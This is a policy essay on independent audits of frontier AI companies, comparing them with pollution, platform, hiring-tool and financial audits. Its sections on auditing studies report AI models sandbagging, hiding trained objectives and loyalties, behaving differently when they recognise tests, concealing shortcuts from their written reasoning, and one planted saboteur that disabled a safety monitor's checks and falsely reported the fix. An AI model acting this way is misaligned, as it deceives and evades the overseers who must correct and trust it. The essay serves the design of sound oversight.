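It is often unclear whether a model's action was misconduct. OpenAI describes a test by Irregular in which the testing environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The model exploited a real website, apparently because it took the site for part of the simulation. A log of the model's actions would show only a break-in, but a tester who could also read its reasoning would have a better chance of telling whether the model was confused or knowingly attacked a real website.

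Results from conduct tests also need a comparison. A model might misbehave in 3 percent of test conversations, but that percentage depends on how tempting the testers made misbehavior. It becomes informative when they test several models with the same conversations.

### Can auditors find flaws nobody told them about?

In most of these tests, the tester knows what to look for, but an auditor also needs to find problems that nobody has described yet. One way to measure this skill is to plant a flaw in a model and see which auditors find it.

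*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated graders used in training and to keep this objective secret. Four teams then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, but the result is what one would expect if access matters a great deal.

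Anthropic later gave the same problem to an AI agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. The agent succeeded in only 13 percent of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. Searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings helped most.

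A larger study found less benefit from access to a model's internals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of behaviour, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58 percent. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse than the best tool, and one reduced the rate to 22 percent.

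The two findings may differ partly because the auditor in AuditBench had no tool for searching the training data, which may have been the bigger advantage in Anthropic's exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the AI auditor sometimes ignored good evidence a tool had turned up, or failed to see what it meant. Human experts might make better use of the same tools. The scoring was generous, since the auditor could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

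Auditors can also raise false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. One team prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers and three harmless but strange. A second team had 160 hours of work to tell them apart. It judged only one of the five correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, which is still fewer than random guessing would get on average.

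The most encouraging result comes from a test of models that were easier to catch because they hadn't been trained to hide their sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work. One of them, when it had to repair a crashing safety monitor, disabled the monitor's checks and reported that the problem was fixed. A human auditor correctly sorted the three saboteurs from two harmless models within two hours, using about 2,100 conversations generated by an automated auditor.

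The automated auditor's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had flagged incriminating conversations from the other two, but these did not stand out in averages over thousands of conversations, many of which contained milder misbehaviour. An outside auditor who receives only average scores from a company could miss similar evidence, and should therefore ask for the individual conversations that scored worst.

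| Exercise | Planted flaw | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | A hidden objective | Three human teams with weights and training data | All three found it |
| Marks and colleagues | A hidden objective | One human team that could only chat | Did not find it |
| Anthropic | The same hidden objective | One AI agent; many agents combined | 13%; 42% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 behaviours in 56 models | AI agent with chat only; with the best tool | 35.5%; 58% |
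| Taylor and colleagues | Hidden ability in two of five models | Human team; the same team allowed to train the models | 1 of 5 right; 2 of 5 right |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Open sabotage in three of five models | A human with an automated auditor | 5 of 5 right |

Auditors do much better when they know roughly what to look for. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors with black-box access detected none of the planted loyalties until they learned whom the models served. Tips from employees could therefore help auditors test models as well as search records.

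Researchers deliberately trained all of these flaws into the models. A flaw that arises by accident might be easier to find, because the model hasn't been trained to hide it, or harder, because nobody would know there was anything to find.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test might behave better during it than it would in ordinary use. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name. The agent had also inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research, despite some countermeasures. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November, reports that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated.

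Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. After the Mythos 5 incident, UK AISI reran the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, which weakens the explanation that it attacked because it thought it was playing a game. Newer Claude models attacked less in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were in a test. They may be better behaved, or they may be more careful when they suspect a test. The attack rate alone can't show which.

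The obvious remedy is to make the tests more realistic by building them from a company's real internal tasks, as Treutlein and colleagues did when they trained their saboteurs. An auditor can also compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in the company's usage logs. If a model never tampers with its monitoring in 2,000 tests but does so twice in a month of ordinary work, the tests have missed behavior that occurs in real use.

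A more direct remedy for hidden abilities is to train the model on the task being tested. Taylor and colleagues found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct example always restored its full performance. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so the method is better at removing sandbagging than at proving that it happened. That hardly matters for a capability test, which is meant to measure how dangerous the model is at its best. But the tester needs permission to train the model, which a public interface usually doesn't give. The method might also work less well on a model that resisted the training strategically, because the sandbagging models in this study had simply been trained to underperform unless a password appeared.

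### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose an auditor searches a model for hidden flaws and finds none. How reassuring that is depends on how often the auditor would have found a flaw if there had been one. If q is the probability of a flaw before the audit, and d is the auditor's detection rate, then the probability of a flaw after a clean result is

q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)]

This assumes the auditor never raises a false alarm. If q is 10 percent and d is 58 percent, the rate for the best tool in AuditBench, a clean result reduces the probability to about 4.5 percent. With chat alone, it falls only to 6.7 percent. The real detection rate could easily be lower, because the best tools lost much of their advantage on the models trained most strongly not to confess.

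Repeating a search helps less when some flaws are much harder to find than others. If each search had a 35.5 percent chance of finding a given flaw, five independent searches would find it 89 percent of the time. But 35.5 percent is an average, and the chance can differ widely between flaws. The chat-only auditor discovered an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to users in only 17. If a method cannot detect a certain kind of flaw, repeating the search will not find it.

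An auditor could measure its detection rate by asking the developer to mix a few models with planted flaws in with the real one, without revealing which is which. The audit report could then state that the auditor caught, say, four of six planted flaws and found nothing in the real model. A small version of this test at Anthropic took two hours, but preparing the flawed models takes longer, and auditors would need new ones each time.

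A company can also decide in advance to treat a model as dangerous when test results are inconclusive. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its framework, so it strengthened the testing of its safeguards and security controls. Zero Energy later supported that rating. If OpenAI had waited for proof, the model might have been in use for weeks with weaker protection. Under such a rule, companies will sometimes restrict harmless models.

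### When written reasoning stops matching conduct

Reading a model's reasoning is the easiest way to learn why it did something, and many conduct tests depend on it. Developers can spoil this evidence by accident. Google described an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During a training run, it meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts but mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. That could teach the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning even if it still took them.

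After the error, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have seen an apparent improvement while missing more than a third of the shortcuts.

Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An auditor can check whether a company follows such a policy by examining the training code and each run's settings, since the model's text may show no sign of the error. A company that finds such a mistake must also decide whether to retrain the model, and an auditor should ask what it decided.

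Testers can also measure the problem from outside the model. They can set tasks where a shortcut is available, work out from the results whether the model took it, and count how often the reasoning mentions it. If the reasoning leaves out a third of the shortcuts, it is still useful for catching the other two thirds, but reasoning that mentions no shortcut is weak evidence that the model did nothing wrong. Examining the model's internal workings may help catch the rest. In the sandbagging exercise, this method correctly indicated deception in one model but also raised false alarms about harmless ones.

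### Testing one version and using another

In November 2026, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit asked the chatbots about voting logistics, such as how and when to vote. In October, 14 percent of all answers were wrong or outdated, and about a third of Claude's were. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface for software developers. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

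If the nonprofit is right, the choice of interface made little difference in this case. But the testers could easily have avoided the dispute by asking every question through both interfaces and publishing the two error rates side by side. The results from the developer interface would have been useful anyway, since many businesses build their products on it and their customers may never see Anthropic's own website.

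Official testers face the same difficulty. When the UK institute ran its tests, between 10 and 13 November, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6.2 Astra, Constantin reports. OpenAI told The Guardian that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards for high-risk hacking requests, according to Thesis9. Approved security professionals can get a more permissive version, with monitoring. One model name therefore covers at least three configurations:

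| Configuration | Who uses it | Does the Zero Energy result apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release, safeguards off | The institute's testers | Yes |
| Public release | Customers | As a measure of what the safeguards must hold back |
| More permissive release | Approved security users | Probably more closely than for the public release, but nobody has published a test |

An audit report should identify the exact model version, its safeguard settings and the interface, so that readers can tell which product the conclusion covers. A digital fingerprint of the model's weights would show whether the company later changed them. It wouldn't reveal a change to a separate filter, so the auditor should also repeat a random sample of the tests on the product after its public release. If the results differ noticeably, the company should have to explain why.

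### Audits that arrive late

The institute finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra four days before OpenAI released it on 17 November, and published its results two weeks after the release. That is quick for a government body. OpenAI may well have seen the findings earlier, but the public didn't see them until the model was already in wide use.

Models could become much better at hacking between audits under the new laws. Illinois requires one audit a year, and the FRONTIER Act would require a report from an IVO at least every six months. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, the tasks would be about 2.4 times as long after six months and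 almost six times as long after a year, and later models did better than the trend predicted.

An auditor who used a test like Zero Energy in a yearly review ending in August 2026 would have found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every attempt. By mid-November, OpenAI was selling a model that succeeded every time. The finding about Sol, though still true, would not have helped anyone decide how to guard the new model.

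Tests also become too easy as models improve. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an older, easier network in UK AISI's tests, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the institute expected it to remain difficult for some time, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time the institute used it. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to only about $2,000. Most of the expense of keeping up is in the skilled work of designing new tests, which an auditor probably could not do in the few weeks of a single engagement.

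Trials with human volunteers are even slower. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the trial's last weeks. A regulator that wanted a laboratory trial before every major release would have to delay each release by months or accept evidence about older models.

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold, and that new releases and serious incidents should trigger a fresh review. For a hacking test, the report on GPT-5.6 Sol could have stated that its conclusion would lapse once OpenAI trained a model that solved 10 percent more of a standard set of hacking tasks. OpenAI would run those tasks on each new model within a day or two, and the auditor would return only when the score reached that threshold. Because developers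 would then have a reason to make their models look weak on the tasks, the auditor would need to run them itself from time to time, on a version it had been allowed to train.

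## Who pays the auditor, and how many auditors there are

If a company decides whether to rehire its auditor, the auditor has a reason to play down any serious flaw it finds. Johnson reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard AI evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Even without a bribe or an outright lie, an auditor might drop a doubtful finding or choose a milder word, and companies will learn which auditors do so.

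Several remedies are available, and each removes only part of the problem:

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random or state assignment | The company can't pick a lenient auditor | The auditor may still want other work from the company |
| Payment from a common fund | The company can't use the fee as a reward | The company may still choose the auditor |
| Re-checks | A second auditor repeats part of the work and may expose false findings | Some judgements can't be repeated like a measurement |
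| Compulsory rotation | The auditor will lose the client anyway, so has less to protect | The company chooses the next auditor, who must learn its systems |
| Licensing | A dishonest auditor can lose the right to work | Officials must first discover the dishonesty |

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has made its more polluting factories hire private auditors, who measure each plant's pollution in three seasons a year and report to the state's pollution board. The board recertified auditors every two years, and a firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

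Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these rules had not made the reports reliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

In 2009 and 2010 the researchers and the board ran a randomised trial with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The 240 plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the rules changed:

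- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about 10 days later.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

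To measure false reporting under the old rules, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of control plants, without warning the auditors. They tested for the same pollutants at the same chimneys and outlets. The results for airborne particles show how the auditors had been cheating:

| Control plants | Auditors' readings | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

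Unlike the auditors' readings, the re-checks did not cluster just below the limit, as they would have if the plants had really been managing their emissions to stay barely legal. Auditors were apparently inventing numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

The new rules cut these false passes by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants it hadn't chosen and wasn't paid by, so the improvement probably didn't come from better firms joining the scheme. Some cheating continued under the new rules, with auditors putting 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the re-checks.

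Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the control plants about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The pollution board tended to save its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants that were far over the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

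Duflo and colleagues can't separate the effects of the four changes because the same plants got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers had not randomised when the payments started. They tentatively estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300.

### From 473 factories to a handful of AI companies

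AI auditors probably have a stronger incentive to please each client than auditors in Gujarat did. An audit team there could audit up to 15 plants a year, and a team with 15 would lose about 7 percent of its work if one plant left. An AI auditor with three clients would lose a third of its work if one left.

Re-checks would work best in compliance audits. A second auditor could draw a new random sample of 60 days and see whether a company's classifiers were running, much as the colleges re-measured a chimney. Re-checks would work less well for adequacy assessments, because two honest experts could disagree about whether the same safeguards are enough. If their pay depended on agreeing, each would have a reason to guess what the other would write.

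With so few companies, it would also be better for regulators to repeat a small, randomly chosen part of every audit than to pick whole audits at random to re-check. If they re-checked each of six yearly audits with a probability of 20 percent, there would be a 26 percent chance of no re-check in a given year.

Random assignment is also harder when there are few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. If only four organisations can audit a frontier developer, and one of them already works for it, only three are left to choose from. An auditor may also need months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. A three-year term during which the company couldn't dismiss the auditor would preserve most of the benefit of random assignment.

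One advantage of a market with a few well-known auditors is that each has a valuable reputation to protect. But Duflo and colleagues point out that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States haven't kept reporting reliably honest without regulation.

### Europe's audits of online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) traces the demand for outside verification to doubts about whether platforms' own data were reliable and complete. However, each platform chooses and pays its auditor.

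Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The consultancy FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm, audited Wikipedia. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the digital services acts first risk assessments* notes that many of the accounting firms already had relationships with the platforms.

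The auditors give an opinion on each legal obligation and on the platform as a whole. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts them up, though KPMG is one of the auditors and has an interest in how the system looks:

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Obligations rated positive | 72% | 79% |
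| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The auditors were willing to fail their clients on some matters. In 2025 they gave 43 percent of the services a negative opinion on the duty to notify people promptly of moderation decisions and explain how to challenge them. A platform can get a negative overall opinion even if it meets most of its obligations, which is why the overall results look much worse than the detailed ones.

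The percentages for obligations leave out the opinions that auditors withheld. For Facebook, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions, including the central ones on assessing and reducing risks to society. EY said the European Commission was investigating Facebook and might have evidence that EY hadn't seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal basis for withholding conclusions for this reason. Albert thinks the auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

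AI auditors could easily do the same. California is suing OpenAI over its loss of control of AI agents, and an auditor might decline to judge the company's controls until the case ends, perhaps years later. The FRONTIER Act's near-total immunity from lawsuits would give an IVO less excuse to wait. More simply, the law could require auditors to reach a conclusion on the available evidence, even during an investigation.

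An auditor that gives negative opinions can lose its client, as FTI did with X. FTI reached conclusions despite an open investigation, and it was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on those duties and then hired BDO, which withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. KPMG found no negative opinions on individual obligations in X's second audit. Some of X's practices may have improved, but we can't tell from the opinions alone because the auditor changed too.

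Of the original 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Wikipedia kept its auditor, Holistic AI, and went from no negative opinions in the first round to the highest share of negative opinions of any service in the second. The comparison exaggerates that share somewhat, because KPMG applied Wikipedia's opinion on each article of the law to every obligation in that article. A small auditor can therefore be hard on a returning client, although Wikipedia, as a nonprofit encyclopedia, may be less intimidating than X.

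Researchers' other main criticism is that the auditors did little testing and often accepted the company's own definitions. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. The law requires platforms to decide users' complaints in a "timely" manner, which Facebook defined as 72 hours. Holznagel found no case where EY called one of Facebook's definitions inadequate. In its report on YouTube, EY also declined to give an opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems"; a similar disclaimer in an AI audit would exclude the model.

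*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. YouTube's auditor said it had validated how the platform tells children from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figure, and reached a positive conclusion. TikTok's auditor said it couldn't get enough evidence on whether users' settings had changed their recommendations throughout the audit period, and reached a negative conclusion. If this pattern continued, auditors would learn that admitting the limits of their evidence hurts their clients. The researchers saw only the public reports, and confidential annexes may contain some of the missing detail.

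Different auditors also interpret the same duty differently. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* examined eight platforms' audits on influencer advertising rules and found that every platform had passed, although the auditors disagreed about what the rules required. A regulator can't compare such results, even if every auditor is honest.

### New York City's law on hiring software

Local Law 144 covers employers in New York City that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

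For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it applies only to tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt or is ignoring the law.

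The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Applicants may not know that software rejected them, and the city's hotline misdirected three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls about the law. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

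Frontier AI laws should be less vulnerable to the first problem, since only a few companies train frontier models and most are well known. But the Comptroller's result is a good argument for re-checking the regulator's work as well as the auditor's. An AI office that waits for complaints would probably hear about even fewer violations than New York City did, because hardly anyone outside an AI developer can see what happens inside it.

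### Who could audit a frontier developer?

Only a few organisations have examined a frontier developer from the inside or tested its unreleased models, and most of them are small:

| Organisation | Type | Recent work | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports; the Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI paid for $400,000 of computing |
| Apollo Research | AI safety research group | Assessment at OpenAI | OpenAI decides how much it can see |
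| Transluce | Nonprofit | Six-week pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI can refuse its requests |
| Irregular | Security company | Hacking tests of OpenAI's models | AI developers are its customers |
| Accenture | Global consultancy | Evaluation inside Anthropic | It also does business with Anthropic |

METR has traditionally relied on donations and declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free access and computing. It still depends on the companies because it needs them to grant it access.

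Accenture has far more staff than the other four combined. In December 2025, it announced a joint business group with Anthropic and a plan to train about 30,000 of its employees to use Claude, Anthropic's model. Accenture would therefore probably not meet the AI Evaluator Forum's proposed conditions for independence.

The big accounting firms have the same kind of problem, and they would have to hire or borrow people who know how to test AI models. They may still get much of the work in Illinois, where the law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from their profession. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract when they lack expertise. An accounting firm could examine the records while METR or Irregular tested the models, but the report should identify who reached each conclusion.

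States are starting to regulate who may audit AI. California's AB 1405 will bar anyone not on its registry from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. These rules might keep out incompetent auditors, but they could also slow the growth of a market that has too few competent ones.

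### What it would cost, and whether government can hire

Funding is a much smaller obstacle than staffing. Fortune reported in January 2026 that AVERI aimed to raise $13 million to pay for 14 staff over two years, or about $460,000 per person per year, including overheads. At that rate, if continuous assessment of one developer took 15 people, it would cost about $7 million a year. Even for a company just above the FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold for continuous assessment, that is about 0.4 percent of average yearly revenue.

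Five such companies would need 75 specialists who understand AI models, security and audit evidence. Many of these specialists could earn more by joining the companies they were auditing. METR and Apollo could not supply that many people without giving up most of their research.

A government can recruit some of the researchers qualified to audit AI companies. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it advertised salaries of up to about £145,000. Leading AI companies paid many researchers several times as much. The institute's staff evidently accepted lower pay for the access and the public purpose, but California may find it difficult to match Britain's budget or overcome its head start.

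The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The government pays for these centres, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. They also have experience with AI and cybersecurity. Adding another organisation would take time, and federal agencies would still make the final decisions, but the government could draw on the centres' experts without hiring them all as civil servants.

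### How far the new schemes go

| Remedy | Illinois's SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else chooses the auditor | No | No | Yes, the state |
| Someone else pays | No | No | Not settled |
| A second auditor re-checks the work | None apparent | Only if the Under Secretary orders another assessment | Not settled |
| Compulsory rotation | None apparent | None apparent | Not settled |
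| Licence | None apparent | For IVOs only | Not settled |

The FRONTIER Act would ban fees that depend on a compliance audit's result, but a company could still replace a harsh auditor the next year. The Gujarat experiment and X's change of auditor both suggest that this ability to switch matters a great deal. Only AB 1 would take the choice of auditor away from the company.

A common fund would not require a new kind of law, since New York already charges large developers for the office that oversees them. The FRONTIER Act would also charge them a yearly fee. Illinois could collect a similar fee, pay auditors at a fixed rate and have a state agency assign them to developers for three years at a time. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

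A shortage of auditors could limit re-checks under the FRONTIER Act. The duty to hire an IVO could take effect when only one IVO has a licence. A sole IVO could not lose clients to a more lenient competitor, but nobody else would have a licence to check its work. If it did a bad job, the Under Secretary would have to either revoke its licence, leaving every company without an assessor, or justify letting it keep the licence.

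## How finance audits companies and supervises banks

US law has required independent audits of listed companies since the 1930s, but for almost 70 years no public body inspected the auditors. Accounting firms reviewed one another instead. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress ended that arrangement by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board's current chairman describes the earlier lack of independent oversight as a structural problem in *Chairman Logothetis Statement on the PCAOB’s Draft Strategic Goals and Objectives* (Logothetis, 2026).

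Large banks also have government examiners, some of whom work inside the bank all year. The AI proposals borrow from both systems. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would resemble an audit firm, and an embedded evaluator under AB 1 would resemble a resident bank examiner.

### How an auditor gathers evidence

An auditor of company accounts gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair "in all material respects" under agreed accounting rules. An error is material if a reasonable investor would probably care about it. Nobody could check every entry in a large company's books, so auditors combine several procedures, which the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, its standard on evidence, defines:

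| Procedure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Read the contract behind a large sale | Someone may have forged it |
| Observation | Watch staff count the goods in a warehouse | It covers one day, and staff may take more care while someone watches |
| Inquiry | Ask a manager why sales rose in December | The manager may be wrong or lying |
| Confirmation | Ask a bank directly how much the company has on deposit | The reply may not really come from the bank |
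| Recalculation | Work out the interest on a loan again | The figures that went into the sum may be false |
| Reperformance | Repeat a check that the company's staff were supposed to make | It covers only the checks the auditor repeats |
| Analysis | Compare reported sales with the number of lorries that left the factory | It can point to a problem without explaining it |

The standard also ranks evidence by reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from the company, and evidence auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. Asking the company's staff is never enough by itself to show that a control works. An auditor can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind, so 50 internal memos repeating one manager's claim are little better evidence than one.

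The auditor's aim is "reasonable assurance", which the PCAOB's *AS 1000* defines as a high level of assurance but not an absolute one. The auditor must reduce audit risk, the chance of approving accounts that are materially wrong, to an "appropriately low level". The standard sets no percentage. Auditors think of the risk as a product:

audit risk = chance that the accounts are materially wrong × chance that the auditor misses it

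Suppose an auditor accepts an audit risk of 5 percent. If there is a 20 percent chance that the accounts are wrong, the auditor can tolerate missing one material error in four. If poor controls raise that chance to 50 percent, the auditor can tolerate missing only one in ten, and has to test much more.

An auditor who gives reasonable assurance can therefore do everything properly and still approve false accounts. An auditor's opinion also isn't a forecast, and a company can go bankrupt the year after it publishes accurate accounts.

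### What failed at Enron

Enron, a Houston energy-trading company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. It had moved debts and bad investments off its books into partnerships, some run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow. Weeks before the bankruptcy, it admitted overstating its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million.

Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, knew about many of these deals. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client because its accounting was so aggressive. They decided to keep it, and an email about the meeting suggested that the fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's in-house accounting experts, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off its Enron work.

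So the auditor had the access and expertise to see the problem, but it had no reason to act that outweighed the fees. The existing check on auditors didn't help either. Deloitte, a rival firm, had reviewed Andersen's quality controls and approved them in a report published a month after Enron's bankruptcy.

Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as a federal investigation approached. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

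### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB as a private nonprofit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator. Public companies and stockbrokers pay for the board through compulsory fees, which total $306 million in 2026, according to Thomson Reuters. The board writes auditing standards and can fine auditors or bar them from the work. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It must publish a report on each inspection, but its criticisms of a firm's internal quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

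The act also limited consulting fees by barring an audit firm from designing a client's financial software, keeping its books or doing most other kinds of consulting for it. A committee of independent directors must now hire and oversee the auditor, instead of the managers whose accounts are under review. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to another partner after five years, although the firm can keep the client indefinitely.

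Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers to assess each year whether the company's controls over its financial reporting work. At larger companies, the auditor must give a separate opinion on the same question. The auditor looks for any "material weakness", a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error will go undetected. A company can have correct accounts and still fail, because the test is whether its controls would have caught an error.

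Congress left one part of the old system in place. The company still chooses its audit firm and pays it.

### Does inspecting the auditors work?

Researchers can't easily compare American audit firms with and without inspections, because the PCAOB inspects them all. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, instead compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect the auditors of the many foreign companies that sell shares in the United States, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in.

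Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect issued more warnings that a client might not survive, and reported more material weaknesses, than auditors it could not inspect. Their clients also manipulated their reported profits less. The two groups of auditors had shown no observable difference before the inspections began. The benefit also appeared in countries that had their own audit regulator.

Unlike the Gujarat study, this isn't a randomised trial, and countries that let foreign inspectors in may have changed in other ways at the same time. But other studies also suggest that inspections improve audits. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (Defond and Lennox, 2017) found that when inspectors criticised more of a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm went on to fail more clients' controls. It did so at clients whose accounts did contain errors, which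 suggests that it wasn't failing them just to please the inspectors. Its fees also went up. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) studied foreign auditors' clients in 55 countries, looking at clients that had no US listing. The auditors' first inspections improved those audits as well, even though the PCAOB has no interest in them.

The inspection results themselves are harder to interpret. The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the figures for the six largest firms:

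| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

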